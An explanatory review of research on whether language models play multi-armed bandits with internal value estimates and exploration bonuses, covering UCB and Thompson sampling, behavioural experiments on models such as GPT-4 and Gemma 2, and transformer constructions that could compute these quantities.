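# Do language models internally represent value estimates and exploration bonuses in bandit problems?

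## What would it mean for a language model to hold a value estimate or an exploration bonus?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a reward each time, without knowing beforehand how rewarding each arm is. Many standard algorithms keep two numbers for each arm, a value estimate of its reward and an exploration bonus that is larger the less often the agent has tried it. A large language model can play a bandit if its prompt describes the arms and past rewards and asks for the next choice. Whether anything like those two numbers then forms inside the model is a separate question from how well it plays, and the answer depends on what would count as finding them.

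### The bandit problem

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the basic bandit problem. In each of T rounds, an agent picks one of K arms and observes a reward drawn from that arm's probability distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the agent. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 or 0, like a click or no click on a headline, and each arm has its own fixed chance of giving a reward of 1. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over all T rounds.

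Bandit problems are hard because the agent never sees the rewards of the arms it did not pick. Picking the arm with the best record so far (exploitation) earns well now, while picking another arm (exploration) may earn less but yields information for later rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the bandit as the simplest setting in which gathering informative data competes with earning high reward.

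The record of an arm boils down to its pull count N, the number of times the agent has chosen it, and its total reward S. The value estimate is the average:

Q = S / N

A greedy agent always picks the arm with the highest Q, so a few unlucky early results can make it abandon the best arm permanently. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues) used a test problem with five arms, where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. If a greedy agent starts by trying each arm once, there is a 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%, chance that the best arm gives no reward and at least one other arm does. The agent then never returns to the best arm, because that arm's average stays at 0 while another's stays above 0. Other unlucky starts have the same effect. In 48% of 1,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds each, the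 greedy agent never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds.

The epsilon-greedy rule is the simplest fix. With probability ε the agent picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks greedily. This random exploration is wasteful because it ignores how often each arm has been pulled. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that has tried one arm 1,000 times with 600 successes, a second arm 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third arm 5 times with 2 successes. The second arm has almost no chance of being the best, while the third might well be, but epsilon-greedy explores them equally often.

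Directed exploration, which means choosing an arm because the agent knows less about it, does take the pull count into account. The best-known version is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. In the form that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed, the agent tries every arm once and afterwards picks the arm with the largest value of

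Q + √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of pulls so far across all arms. The second term is the exploration bonus. It halves when N quadruples, and because of the ln t it creeps upward for an arm that the agent leaves alone, so that a neglected arm eventually gets another turn.

The shape of the bonus follows from a standard inequality. For N independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by at least a is at most exp(−2a²N). Putting the bonus in place of a turns this into exp(−4 ln t), or 1/t⁴. An arm's true mean therefore rarely lies above the sum of its value estimate and its bonus, and that sum is the "upper confidence bound" of the name. (The full proof takes more care, since N itself depends on earlier rewards.)

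Other papers define the bonus differently. Slivkins uses the total number of rounds T in the logarithm where Auer and colleagues use t, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues drop the logarithm and use √(1/N). *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses α√(ln t / N), where α is an adjustable weight on exploration. Within a single history, all of these are proportional to 1/√N, so a quantity inside a model that tracked one would track the others equally well. Across histories of different lengths, they are no longer proportional to each other, so a researcher has to specify which bonus they are looking for.

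Thompson sampling, the other standard method, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward, draws one random value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm that has rarely been tried has a wide distribution and sometimes produces the highest draw, so the method explores without computing a bonus.

### Five buttons after fifty pulls

Suppose an agent has five buttons that each give a reward of 1 or 0, and has pressed them 50 times in total. If t is the total number of presses, 2 ln t is about 7.82.

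| Button | Pulls (N) | Wins (S) | Value estimate (Q) | Bonus √(2 ln t / N) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| Green | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| Red | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 1.64 |
| Purple | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.61 | 1.95 |

A greedy agent presses blue. A UCB agent presses purple, the button with the worst record, because it has been pressed only three times, which is very little evidence. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 presses blue 92% of the time and each of the other buttons 2% of the time.

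The size of purple's lead under UCB depends on the constant in the bonus. With the smaller bonus √(1/N), purple leads only narrowly, at 0.911 against 0.908 for yellow and 0.82 for blue. With the larger bonus in the table, all five sums exceed 1, the highest reward a button can give, so they are uninformative as upper bounds on the true means. The agent can still use their order, which here is exactly the reverse of the order by number of pulls, so an agent that simply pressed the least-pressed button would also choose purple.

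Green and yellow are the most useful pair in the table for separating the value estimate from the bonus. Their value estimates are identical, but yellow's bonus is higher because the agent has pressed green twice as often. A quantity inside a model that tracked only value would be the same for both buttons, while one that tracked the bonus would be higher for yellow.

### How a history reaches a language model

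An ordinary bandit algorithm stores Q and N as program variables, whereas a language model is given text. In their prompts, Krishnamurthy and colleagues first explain the problem (five coloured buttons, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward, and a fixed number of rounds), then give the history, then ask which button to press next. The history varies most in ways that matter here, and Nie and colleagues distinguish two main forms of it.

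A raw history lists every past choice and its reward in order. For the five buttons above, it would be fifty lines, each with a colour and a 1 or a 0. It does not include any button's value estimate or pull count. To get 0.60 for blue, a model would have to find the twenty blue lines, count those with a reward of 1 and divide by twenty.

A summarised history has one line per arm with its pull count N and average reward. Blue's line would read something like "pressed 20 times with average reward 0.60". The experimenter's code has already calculated the average, so the model doesn't need to compute the value estimate. The model also has most of what it needs for the exploration bonus, because the text includes N and the number of rounds played, but it would still have to combine them into something like 1/√N.

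Nie and colleagues also went further with what they call algorithm-guided support, in which their code computes each arm's value estimate and exploration bonus and puts both in the prompt. The model then only has to add the two numbers for each arm and compare the sums.

These formats affect what a finding inside the model would show. If a researcher finds the number 0.60 in a model's activations after a summarised history, the model may simply have copied it from the prompt. The same finding after a raw history would mean that the model had tracked the rewards itself as a bandit algorithm does, or done something close to it. A summary also drops the order of events, so a model could use the outcome of the last press of blue only with a raw history. This doesn't affect UCB, which needs only Q, N and t.

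Written reasoning makes the distinction even harder to draw. In some of their prompts, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ask the model to think step by step before it answers. A model that works out the average for each button in writing has produced its own summary, and it can read those numbers from the text when it names a colour.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. We need a few terms for how transformers work to describe where in a model a value estimate could be.

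A program first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words; "blue" may be one token and "0.60" several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. At each token position, every layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds that update to the current vector. This running sum is the residual stream at that position. It starts with little more than the token's identity, and by the later layers it can contain a good deal of information about the preceding text.

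A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, unlike its weights, which training fixes and which are the same for every text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, including "blue" and "purple". Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so anything in the fifty lines of a raw history that affects the choice must reach that final position. A value estimate for blue might form at one of the tokens for "blue" and move to the end later, or it might form only at the end. It might also be present in layer 15 and gone by layer 30, once the model has computed its choice. Researchers therefore examine activations layer by layer and have to decide which token positions to look at.

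Researchers in this area often call one coordinate of the residual-stream vector a neuron, though many papers use the word only for units inside a layer's own computation. The simplest way for a model to hold a value estimate would be a single neuron that rises and falls with Q. There is no particular reason to expect this, because a quantity can also lie along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Suppose one neuron equals Q + 10m and another equals 10m, where m is an unrelated feature of the text that varies about as much as Q does. Subtracting the second from the first gives exactly Q. But someone who checked neurons one at a time would see at most a faint association with Q, because the first neuron mostly follows m and the second follows only m.

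### Decoding, use and as-if behaviour

A model holds a value estimate for blue if some feature of its activations varies with blue's Q from one history to the next. The feature can be on any scale, so the digits 0.60 need not appear anywhere in the model. The same is true of the exploration bonus. But "the model has a value estimate" can still mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

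Holding a value estimate can mean that the estimate is decodable, so that some formula can take the activations at some layer and position and return something close to Q, even for histories not used to fit the formula. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to make this prediction. Success is stronger evidence when the formula is simple. The activations across a whole prompt contain enough information to reconstruct the raw history, so a complex enough decoder could do the counting and dividing itself, even if the language model never did. A weighted sum of neurons at one position is less able to do this.

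A stronger claim is that the model uses the value estimate when it chooses, and testing this requires intervention. A researcher could leave the text unchanged and alter the activations so that the value decoded for blue drops from 0.60 to 0.30. If the model relies on that value, it should become less likely to choose blue. To test the bonus, the researcher could lower purple's bonus without changing its value estimate. If the model uses the bonus, it should then become less likely to choose purple. Decoding a quantity from the activations does not show that the model uses it. After a summarised history, the pull counts are in the text, so the activations probably contain traces of them, even if the model chooses greedily and the traces never affect its choice.

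The third claim is only that the model chooses as if it had the quantity. The evidence for this is the model's choices, and a single choice is very weak evidence. A model that presses purple after the history in the table may be weighing a bonus, but it may also be pressing the least-pressed button, choosing at random, or naming whichever option came last in the list. Pressing blue fits the greedy rule, but it fits equally well with pressing the button that has the most total wins, which requires no division and no value estimate.

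More data narrows the possibilities, but only somewhat. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the same decision problems to language models and to standard algorithms and counted how often each picked the arm with the fewest pulls. UCB did so in 46% of cases when the histories came from random play and in 9% when they came from UCB, so a researcher who knew only the percentages could easily have thought they came from two different rules.

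The same group judged that the one GPT-4 set-up that explored well in their experiments "behaves most similarly to TS" (Thompson sampling). They based this on which buttons GPT-4 pressed and how often, so it is an as-if claim. Even a perfect match would not be evidence of an exploration bonus inside GPT-4, because Thompson sampling has none. The group could not inspect GPT-4's activations either, since OpenAI's interface returns only text. The other two claims can be tested only on models whose weights are available to researchers, such as Llama 3 8B.

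## Do language models choose as if they had an exploration bonus?

An exploration bonus would make a language model prefer the less-tried of two arms with equal value estimates. Researchers can test for this preference by recording thousands of the model's choices, without access to its activations. They have found little sign of it in models that answer immediately, but some models show it when they reason in writing first, at least in simple problems.

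### Estimating a bonus from choices

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a regression that the psychologist Samuel Gershman had earlier applied to people choosing between two arms. For every choice, the researcher uses the history to work out what a player could reasonably believe about each arm. This belief has a mean, Q, which after a few pulls is very close to the arm's average reward, and a standard deviation, S, which measures how uncertain the player should be about the arm. As long as the arms don't change, S shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled, so it behaves like the bonus in UCB.

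The regression uses three quantities:

- the value difference, V = Q₁ − Q₂
- the relative uncertainty, RU = S₁ − S₂
- the total uncertainty, TU = √(S₁² + S₂²)

It then estimates the three weights in

P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, and 2 becomes about 98%).

Each weight corresponds to a way of choosing. If an agent adds a bonus of φS to each arm's value estimate and picks the arm with the larger sum, comparing the sums with random error of fixed size σ, it picks arm 1 with probability Φ((V + φRU)/σ). The weight w₂, which measures directed exploration, therefore equals φ/σ and is zero if there is no bonus. Under Thompson sampling, the difference between the draws for the two arms has mean V and standard deviation TU, so the agent picks arm 1 with probability Φ(V/TU). This makes w₃ equal to 1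 and the other two weights zero. The weight w₃ measures the kind of random exploration that fades as the agent learns. A purely greedy agent has a very large w₁ and zero for the other two weights.

In Gershman's task, an arm has an S of about 3.0 after one pull and 1.6 after four. If two arms have equal value estimates but one has been pulled once and the other four times, Thompson sampling picks each arm half the time, while an agent with a bonus favours the arm pulled once. If both arms have been pulled equally often and one has a value estimate 2 points higher, the bonuses cancel out. Thompson sampling then picks the better arm 68% of the time after one pull each and 82% after four pulls each, while an agent with a bonus and a fixed error picks it equally often in both cases.

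With this method, players choose which arms they learn about. They pull good arms more often, so the arms they know least about also tend to have low value estimates. When a player avoids one of these arms, it is hard to tell whether the cause is its low value or the uncertainty about it. The horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoids this problem by dictating the first four choices of every game. In some games the player must try each of two arms twice, and in others one arm once and the other three times. The player then gets either one free choice or six.

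Information is useless in a game with only one free choice, because the player has no later choice to use it on. If a player picks the less-tried arm more often on the first of six free choices than on a single free choice, the increase measures directed exploration. The same comparison measures random exploration in games with two forced pulls of each arm, using the increase in choices of the arm with the lower average. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave a version of this task to GPT-3 in 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, they found only limited directed exploration.

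### GPT-4 and the best arm

The first large set of bandit experiments on language models did not use a regression. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead counted how often a model lost track of the best arm. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, all models from 2023, and built 32 prompt designs from five two-way options:

- a story about buttons or about advertisements
- neutral wording or a hint to balance exploration and exploitation
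- a raw or a summarised history
- a request for one arm or for a probability for each arm
- an immediate answer or written reasoning first

Their main measure was the share of runs in which the agent never chose the best arm in the second half of the game. The table gives this share and the average number of pulls for the least-chosen button, for some of the agents in the five-button problem with 100 rounds.

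| Agent | Runs | Best arm never chosen in last 50 rounds | Greedy choices | Pulls of the least-chosen arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% | 76% | 3.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 1% | 62% | 5.6 |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 48% | 100% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, raw history, immediate answer | 10 | 50% | 52% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, summary, immediate answer | 10 | 60% | 99% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4, summary, hint, reasoning | 10 | 30% | 93% | 1.8 |
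| GPT-4, summary, hint, reasoning, repeated request to reason | 10 | 0% | 69% | 6.6 |

When GPT-4 was given a summary of the history and wrote no reasoning, it almost always made the greedy choice. With the raw history, it made the greedy choice only about half the time, but this was not directed exploration, because it pulled its least-chosen button less than once in 100 rounds on average. An agent with the usual exploration bonus would have tried every button within the first five rounds.

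Only the set-up in the last row worked. It differs from the one above it only in that the prompt ends by repeating the request to reason step by step. When asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, GPT-4 avoided abandoning the best button but kept pressing all five about equally often, which also lowered its reward. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

Because ten runs are few, Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the successful set-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds. GPT-4 lost the best arm in 3% of runs when it had a summary of the history, and in 12% when it had the raw history. That is a difference of one run against five, which chance could easily produce, although the group treats it as a fundamental difference in behaviour. The evidence that both set-ups differ from the greedy algorithm, which lost the best arm in 47% of runs, is much stronger.

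### Immediate answers in newer models

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a bandit with two arms, Planet X and Planet Y, using 200 runs of 100 rounds in each condition. The models could answer with only a single token, so they could not reason in writing and had to choose straight after reading the raw history. This makes the experiment especially relevant to what activations contain.

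In one condition, both planets paid out with probability 0.25. UCB would split its choices roughly evenly, because choosing a planet lowers that planet's bonus. With the least random sampling settings, the models instead made at least 80% of their choices on a single planet in 90% to 97% of runs. After a round without a reward, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

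In the other condition, X paid out with probability 0.75 and Y with 0.25, and the models chose Y in only two to five of 100 rounds. The UCB formula of Auer and colleagues would choose Y about 13 or 14 times in the same number of rounds, if each option's average reward equals its true mean. The models' choices show no sign of a bonus that would lead them back to a neglected option. Still, about 73 or 74 of their rounds paid out, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X.

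It is less clear that these models were following a value estimate. They almost always chose X in the first round, and X was the better planet in the unequal condition, so a model that repeated its first choice would have scored just as well.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices. In it, the estimated value of a planet moves towards each new reward from that planet, and a parameter sets how strictly the player follows the higher value. They capped this parameter at 5, and nearly all of the fits ended at the cap. The group takes this as evidence that the language models choose almost deterministically. However, with rewards of 0 and 1, a player at the cap would still pick the lower-valued planet 8% of the time when the values differ by 0.5. The fits may have hit the cap because they had no term for repeating the previous choice, a possibility that Wang and colleagues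 raise for later work. The learning model also had no bonus term, so it cannot test for a bonus, and the evidence for or against one comes from the switching rates.

### Written reasoning and directed exploration

Zhang and colleagues did include a bonus. Their main fit gives every arm a score,

Q + φS + ρ (if the player chose this arm last time)

and assumes that the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to exp(β × score). A positive φ is a bonus for uncertainty, a negative φ is an aversion to it, ρ is a tendency to repeat the last choice, and a low β means more random choices. The repetition term matters because a player who keeps choosing the same arm also keeps choosing the arm it knows most about. A fit without ρ would mistake this habit for an aversion to uncertainty.

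The group first tested the method on simulated players whose rules they knew. When they simulated choices with an average φ of 0.879, close to their estimate for people, the fit returned 0.872. UCB's choices gave a large positive φ, as expected. But UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy also gave a positive ρ, although none of them has a built-in preference for repeating choices. They repeat choices because the same arm often stays ahead for many rounds. The fitted values therefore describe a pattern of choices, and they can be positive even when the player lacks the corresponding component.

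The group then compared people with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on two tasks. In the simpler one, each game had two arms and ten rounds, and the arms' mean rewards stayed fixed. When the models answered immediately, they showed less directed exploration and chose more randomly than the 45 human players. When the prompt asked them to "think out loud" first, φ rose in all three. GPT-4o-mini stayed below the human level, Gemini came close to it and DeepSeek exceeded it. OpenAI's o3-mini, which produces its own reasoning before it answers, also exceeded the human level when set to reason at length.

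The harder task had four arms and 300 rounds, and the mean rewards drifted over time. Even an arm with a hundred pulls may have changed since the last one, so a useful bonus has to reflect how long ago the player last tried the arm as well as N. The 31 human players still explored in a directed way. For Gemini and DeepSeek, φ was negative, and written reasoning brought it closer to zero but not above it. Reasoning didn't help GPT-4o-mini, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two models whose built-in reasoning the researchers could adjust, also fell short of effective directed exploration.

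Written reasoning thus seems to produce something like an exploration bonus in short, stable problems. The model's activations need not encode this bonus, because the final choice can depend on a sentence the model has just written, such as "I have tried the second arm only once, so I should learn more about it". Choices made without written reasoning are better evidence of what models compute from the history alone, and they show little or no directed exploration.

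A related experiment suggests that reasoning helps models draw conclusions from evidence more than it helps them decide what evidence to gather. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* compared people and models with the best possible strategy on a task that separates these two steps. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but made only a modest difference to how well they chose what to sample.

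*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) also tested exploration and exploitation separately, partly on contextual bandits, in which the agent receives some information about the situation before each choice. Models without built-in reasoning exploited past data less well than a simple linear regression, even when they could use tools or a summary. They were more useful for exploring very large sets of actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest sensible candidates. This kind of exploration relies on the meaning of the descriptions, unlike an exploration bonus, which depends only on how often the agent has tried each arm.

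### Labels and negative rewards

The words can also mislead a model. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a three-armed bandit with a summarised history and let them reason. They measured regret, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best arm, on a scale from 0 (always the best arm) to 1 (always the worst).

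When the labels were meaningless strings such as "f4tjo5" and the rewards had no random variation, Qwen and Gemini had a regret of 0.15 or 0.16, almost the same as UCB's 0.15. OLMo's was between 0.29 and 0.47. When the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00, depending on the story in the prompt. A regret of 1.00 means that OLMo chose the worst arm in every round, so it never observed the other two arms' rewards. Gemini's regret was much lower with these labels, between 0.17 and 0.27.

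The close match with UCB under meaningless labels is weaker evidence for a bonus than it appears. The researchers measured exploration by how many different arms a model had tried, which can't exceed three. With constant rewards, one pull of an arm reveals its value, so a model can explore fully by trying each arm once and then choosing greedily, without a bonus that shrinks gradually with the pull count.

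Austin and colleagues also found that models explored far more after negative rewards than after positive ones. They attribute this to an expectation, learned in training, about the usual scale of rewards. Once UCB has tried every arm, subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't change its choices, because it lowers each arm's sum of value estimate and bonus equally. But a greedy agent that assumes an untried arm will give a reward of about zero would stay with an arm that gives 25 and leave one that gives −25. So what looks like exploration after negative rewards is consistent with an agent that follows only its value estimates.

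### Correct UCB calculations, greedy choices

One possible explanation for this is that the models lack the relevant knowledge, and would explore well if they knew the UCB rule and could do the arithmetic. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this on Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the value for each arm and then act on the result, over 64 bandits of 50 rounds each. They counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right arm first.

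Gemma's calculations were correct 87% of the time. But even when they were correct, it chose the arm with the highest UCB value in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it made what Schmied and colleagues call the greedy choice (they give 64% in their introduction). They call this failure to act on correct calculations the "knowing-doing gap".

They use an unusual definition of a greedy choice, counting any choice of the arm with the highest UCB value among those the model has already tried. That arm can differ from the one with the highest UCB value overall only if the overall highest is an untried arm. So in those 58% of cases, Gemma calculated the highest UCB value for an untried arm but chose a familiar one. This is a failure to explore, but it does not show that Gemma ignored the bonus when it compared familiar arms.

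Other results from the same experiments also point to untried arms as the main problem. With ten arms and written reasoning, Gemma 2 27B and 9B tried only 65% of the arms in 50 rounds on average, and the 2B version tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models tried most of these arms in the first ten rounds and hardly any new ones after that. When the researchers started the 27B model with one pull of every arm, it came close to UCB's performance, so it could use the information well enough once it had it.

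Schmied and colleagues also ran a test that, unlike the two-planet experiment, separates the effect of value from that of habit. They took histories of random choices and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. Gemma 2 2B then chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, whatever its reward, while the 27B version did so only 14% of the time and mostly picked arms with high rewards. The small model was more likely to choose an arm the more often it had been pulled, which is the opposite of what an exploration bonus would produce.

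Training can change these habits. Schmied et al. and *When Greedy Wins* (2025) both report that language models trained on expert play performed about as well as UCB, but most studies test models without such training.

### What to expect inside a greedy model

A model that reliably picks the arm with the highest average must get that information to the final token, so we have reason to expect its activations to contain something related to value. They need not contain a separate estimate for each arm. The difference V is enough to choose between two arms, and a model choosing among five might represent only which arm is ahead. The expectation is reasonable for GPT-4 with a summary and for Gemma 2 27B, but weaker for Gemma 2 2B, which could copy the most frequent arm without tracking rewards. Llama 3 8B is between the two Gemma models in size, so its size alone doesn't tell us which of them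 it resembles.

There is no similar reason to expect an exploration bonus. A greedy model's choices depend only on the average rewards, so they give no evidence that the model computes a bonus from the pull counts or uses one to choose.

Models that prefer familiar arms may also contain a signal that looks like an exploration bonus. To choose the most frequent arm, Gemma 2 2B has to be sensitive to how often each arm appears in the history, so it may well contain a signal that tracks N. That signal would correlate negatively with 1/√N. A researcher who looked for correlations of either sign could mistake it for an exploration bonus, even though it has the opposite effect on the choice.

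## Could a transformer compute these quantities from the text of a history?

A transformer could compute both the value estimate and the exploration bonus from a raw history in only a few steps. Researchers have proved more general results of this kind and have trained transformers to play bandits well. But this doesn't mean a language model trained on ordinary text does the same calculation, especially since there are several ways to explore without a bonus.

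### Counting with attention

Each transformer layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. At a given position, a head scores every token up to that point, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the residual stream. The softmax function computes the weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights sum to 1 and tokens with equal scores get equal weights. The second part is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately and can approximate operations such as division and square roots.

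An attention head can easily average rewards, but the average doesn't preserve the number of pulls. If a head gives equal weight to every reward from the blue button, it outputs blue's value estimate, which is the same for 12 wins in 20 pulls as for 3 wins in 5. The model can recover the count if the head also attends to a token that is always present, such as the special token at the start of every text in many language models.

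With a raw history, the calculation for blue could go like this:

1. In an early layer, a head at each reward token attends to the colour just before it and copies that colour. The reward token then holds both the reward and the button it came from.
2. In a later layer, a head at the final token gives a score of 0 to blue's N rewards and to the start token, and a very low score to everything else. Each of these N + 1 tokens gets a weight of almost exactly 1/(N + 1).
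3. The head outputs the weight on the start token, w = 1/(N + 1), and the average reward over all N + 1 tokens. The start token counts as a reward of 0, so this average is S/(N + 1).
4. The feed-forward network calculates Q = [S/(N + 1)] / (1 − w) and 1/N = w/(1 − w).

Both formulas work because 1 − w equals N/(N + 1). The bonus also requires t, the total number of pulls. Another head can supply t by giving equal weight to the start token and every reward, whatever its colour, which puts a weight of 1/(t + 1) on the start token. The bonus is then √(2 ln(t) × w/(1 − w)).

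The table works through the first and last buttons of the five-button example, in which t is 50.

| Quantity | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls (N) and wins (S) | 20 and 12 | 3 and 1 |
| Weight on the start token, w | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| Average with the start token, S/(N + 1) | 12/21 = 0.571 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| Value estimate, Q | 0.571/0.952 = 0.60 | 0.250/0.750 = 0.33 |
| w/(1 − w), which equals 1/N | 0.05 | 0.33 |
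| Bonus, √(2 ln t / N) | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| Sum | 1.23 | 1.95 |

These are the same sums a UCB program calculates. To compare all five buttons, the model could use one head per button, or the same head at five positions where the prompt names the colours.

In a real model the result would be approximate. If the scores for the other buttons' rewards were 5 points lower than those for purple's, each of those 47 rewards would get 0.7% as much weight as a purple one, and together they would make purple appear to have 3.3 pulls instead of 3. Large counts are also hard to tell apart, since w falls from 0.25 to 0.20 between the third pull and the fourth but only from 0.0099 to 0.0098 between the 100th and the 101st. This matters less, because the bonus also barely changes at large counts.

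This construction illustrates what the architecture allows, but researchers have not found this circuit in a trained model. It suggests that a value estimate is easier to compute than a bonus, because one averaging head is enough for the value estimate, while the bonus also needs the start token, the total number of pulls and a square root.

A model might also stop after step 3 and use S/(N + 1) as its value estimate. Green and yellow have the same average reward of 0.50, but S/(N + 1) is 0.46 for green and 0.43 for yellow, because yellow has fewer pulls. Such a model would slightly favor the button with more pulls, which is the opposite of what an exploration bonus does.

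### Proofs for UCB, Thompson sampling and value learning

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) proved in *Transformers as Decision Makers* that transformers can closely approximate LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each arm has known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown and are the same for every arm. LinUCB estimates them from past rewards with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It then adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, which is larger for arms whose features have appeared less often in past choices.

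An ordinary bandit is the special case in which each arm has a single feature that no other arm shares. The value estimate is then S/(N + λ) and the bonus is α/√(N + λ), where α sets the size of the bonus. If λ is 1, these equal S/(N + 1) and α√w. The attention head in the construction therefore already outputs the value estimate, and computing the bonus takes only a square root and a multiplication.

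The theorem concerns a slightly random version of LinUCB, which strongly favours the arm with the largest sum. For any small tolerance ε, there is a transformer whose log-probability for each arm in each round is within ε of the algorithm's. It needs at most four attention heads per arm, and its number of layers grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. It needs these layers because it solves the regression by gradient descent, which improves the estimate step by step. An ordinary bandit doesn't require these repeated steps, because each arm has its own average. Lin and colleagues also proved a similar result for Thompson sampling, assuming that the unknown weights and the reward noise are normally distributed.

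The LinUCB proof assumes that the noise, features and weights are bounded. The transformer receives vectors that already encode the round, the arm's features and the reward, so it doesn't have to extract them from text. Its attention uses ReLU, which replaces negative scores with 0, instead of softmax. This makes counting easier because ReLU weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head's output can grow with the number of matching tokens even without a start token.

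*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the softmax but studied a different problem. Its transformer reads a record of an agent moving between states and estimates the value of a state, which is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards. The paper showed that, with suitable weights, each layer performs one step of temporal-difference (TD) learning. The TD error is the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current state. Each layer changes a state's estimated value by a weighted average of these errors, with more weight on errors from similar states.

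If later rewards are ignored and the head attends only to visits to the same state, the first layer is enough to compute the average reward. This is the same averaging head as before, so its output doesn't include the number of visits. The proof doesn't cover exploration, because Xie and colleagues assume that a fixed policy chooses the agent's actions.

The group also trained a three-layer model on randomly generated tasks. Its weights came to resemble those in the proof, adding the reward and the next state's value and subtracting the current value. This suggests that training can find such a solution, but the group restricted the weights so that the model couldn't overwrite the features or rewards, and showed the weights from the point in training where they matched the proof best.

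These proofs show only that suitable weights exist, which doesn't establish what a pretrained language model does. Lin and colleagues also show that a large enough transformer trained on enough games played by their version of LinUCB will imitate it. But this result covers only games like those in the training data, and in their early experiments the trained models did poorly when the rewards had a different distribution or the games were longer. A language model's training text probably contains very few bandit histories in which a UCB agent makes the choices.

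### Transformers trained on bandits

Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced the decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, in 2023. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is trained. A program creates many bandits and generates a history for each, for example by choosing arms at random. The transformer reads the history and predicts which arm is truly best, which the program knows. Each pull is a single token containing both the arm and the reward, so the model doesn't need the tagging step from the construction. Its fixed start token could serve as the one in the construction.

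This training can produce exploration without any instruction to explore. The best arm is still uncertain after a short history, so the most accurate model outputs each arm's probability of being the best. If the program then picks arms at random with these probabilities, it is doing exactly Thompson sampling.

In practice, Lin and colleagues trained a small transformer this way on 100,000 games, each with five arms and 200 rounds, and its regret was close to that of Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues tested whether such models sample from a posterior, the probability distribution that follows from a prior belief and the evidence. If a posterior sampler plays a bandit with rewards of 0 and 1, its choices should depend only on the number of pulls and wins for each arm, not on the order of the rounds. They sorted the rounds in each history so that those with reward 0 came first, and compared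 the model's probabilities before and after sorting.

The average probabilities changed at every history length tested, from 50 to 500 rounds. For rewards of 0 and 1, the p-values were all below 10⁻⁷⁹, but each test used 5,000 histories, enough that even a small change can produce a tiny p-value. The tests rule out exact posterior sampling but not a good approximation of it.

Chen and colleagues also trained variants that predict rewards, and had them generate continuations of a game. A posterior sampler's probabilities should stay the same on average over these continuations, because updating a posterior on data drawn from its own predictions doesn't change it on average. The variants failed this test in nearly every setting. One variant that failed had regret that closely followed Thompson sampling's in bandits with normally distributed rewards.

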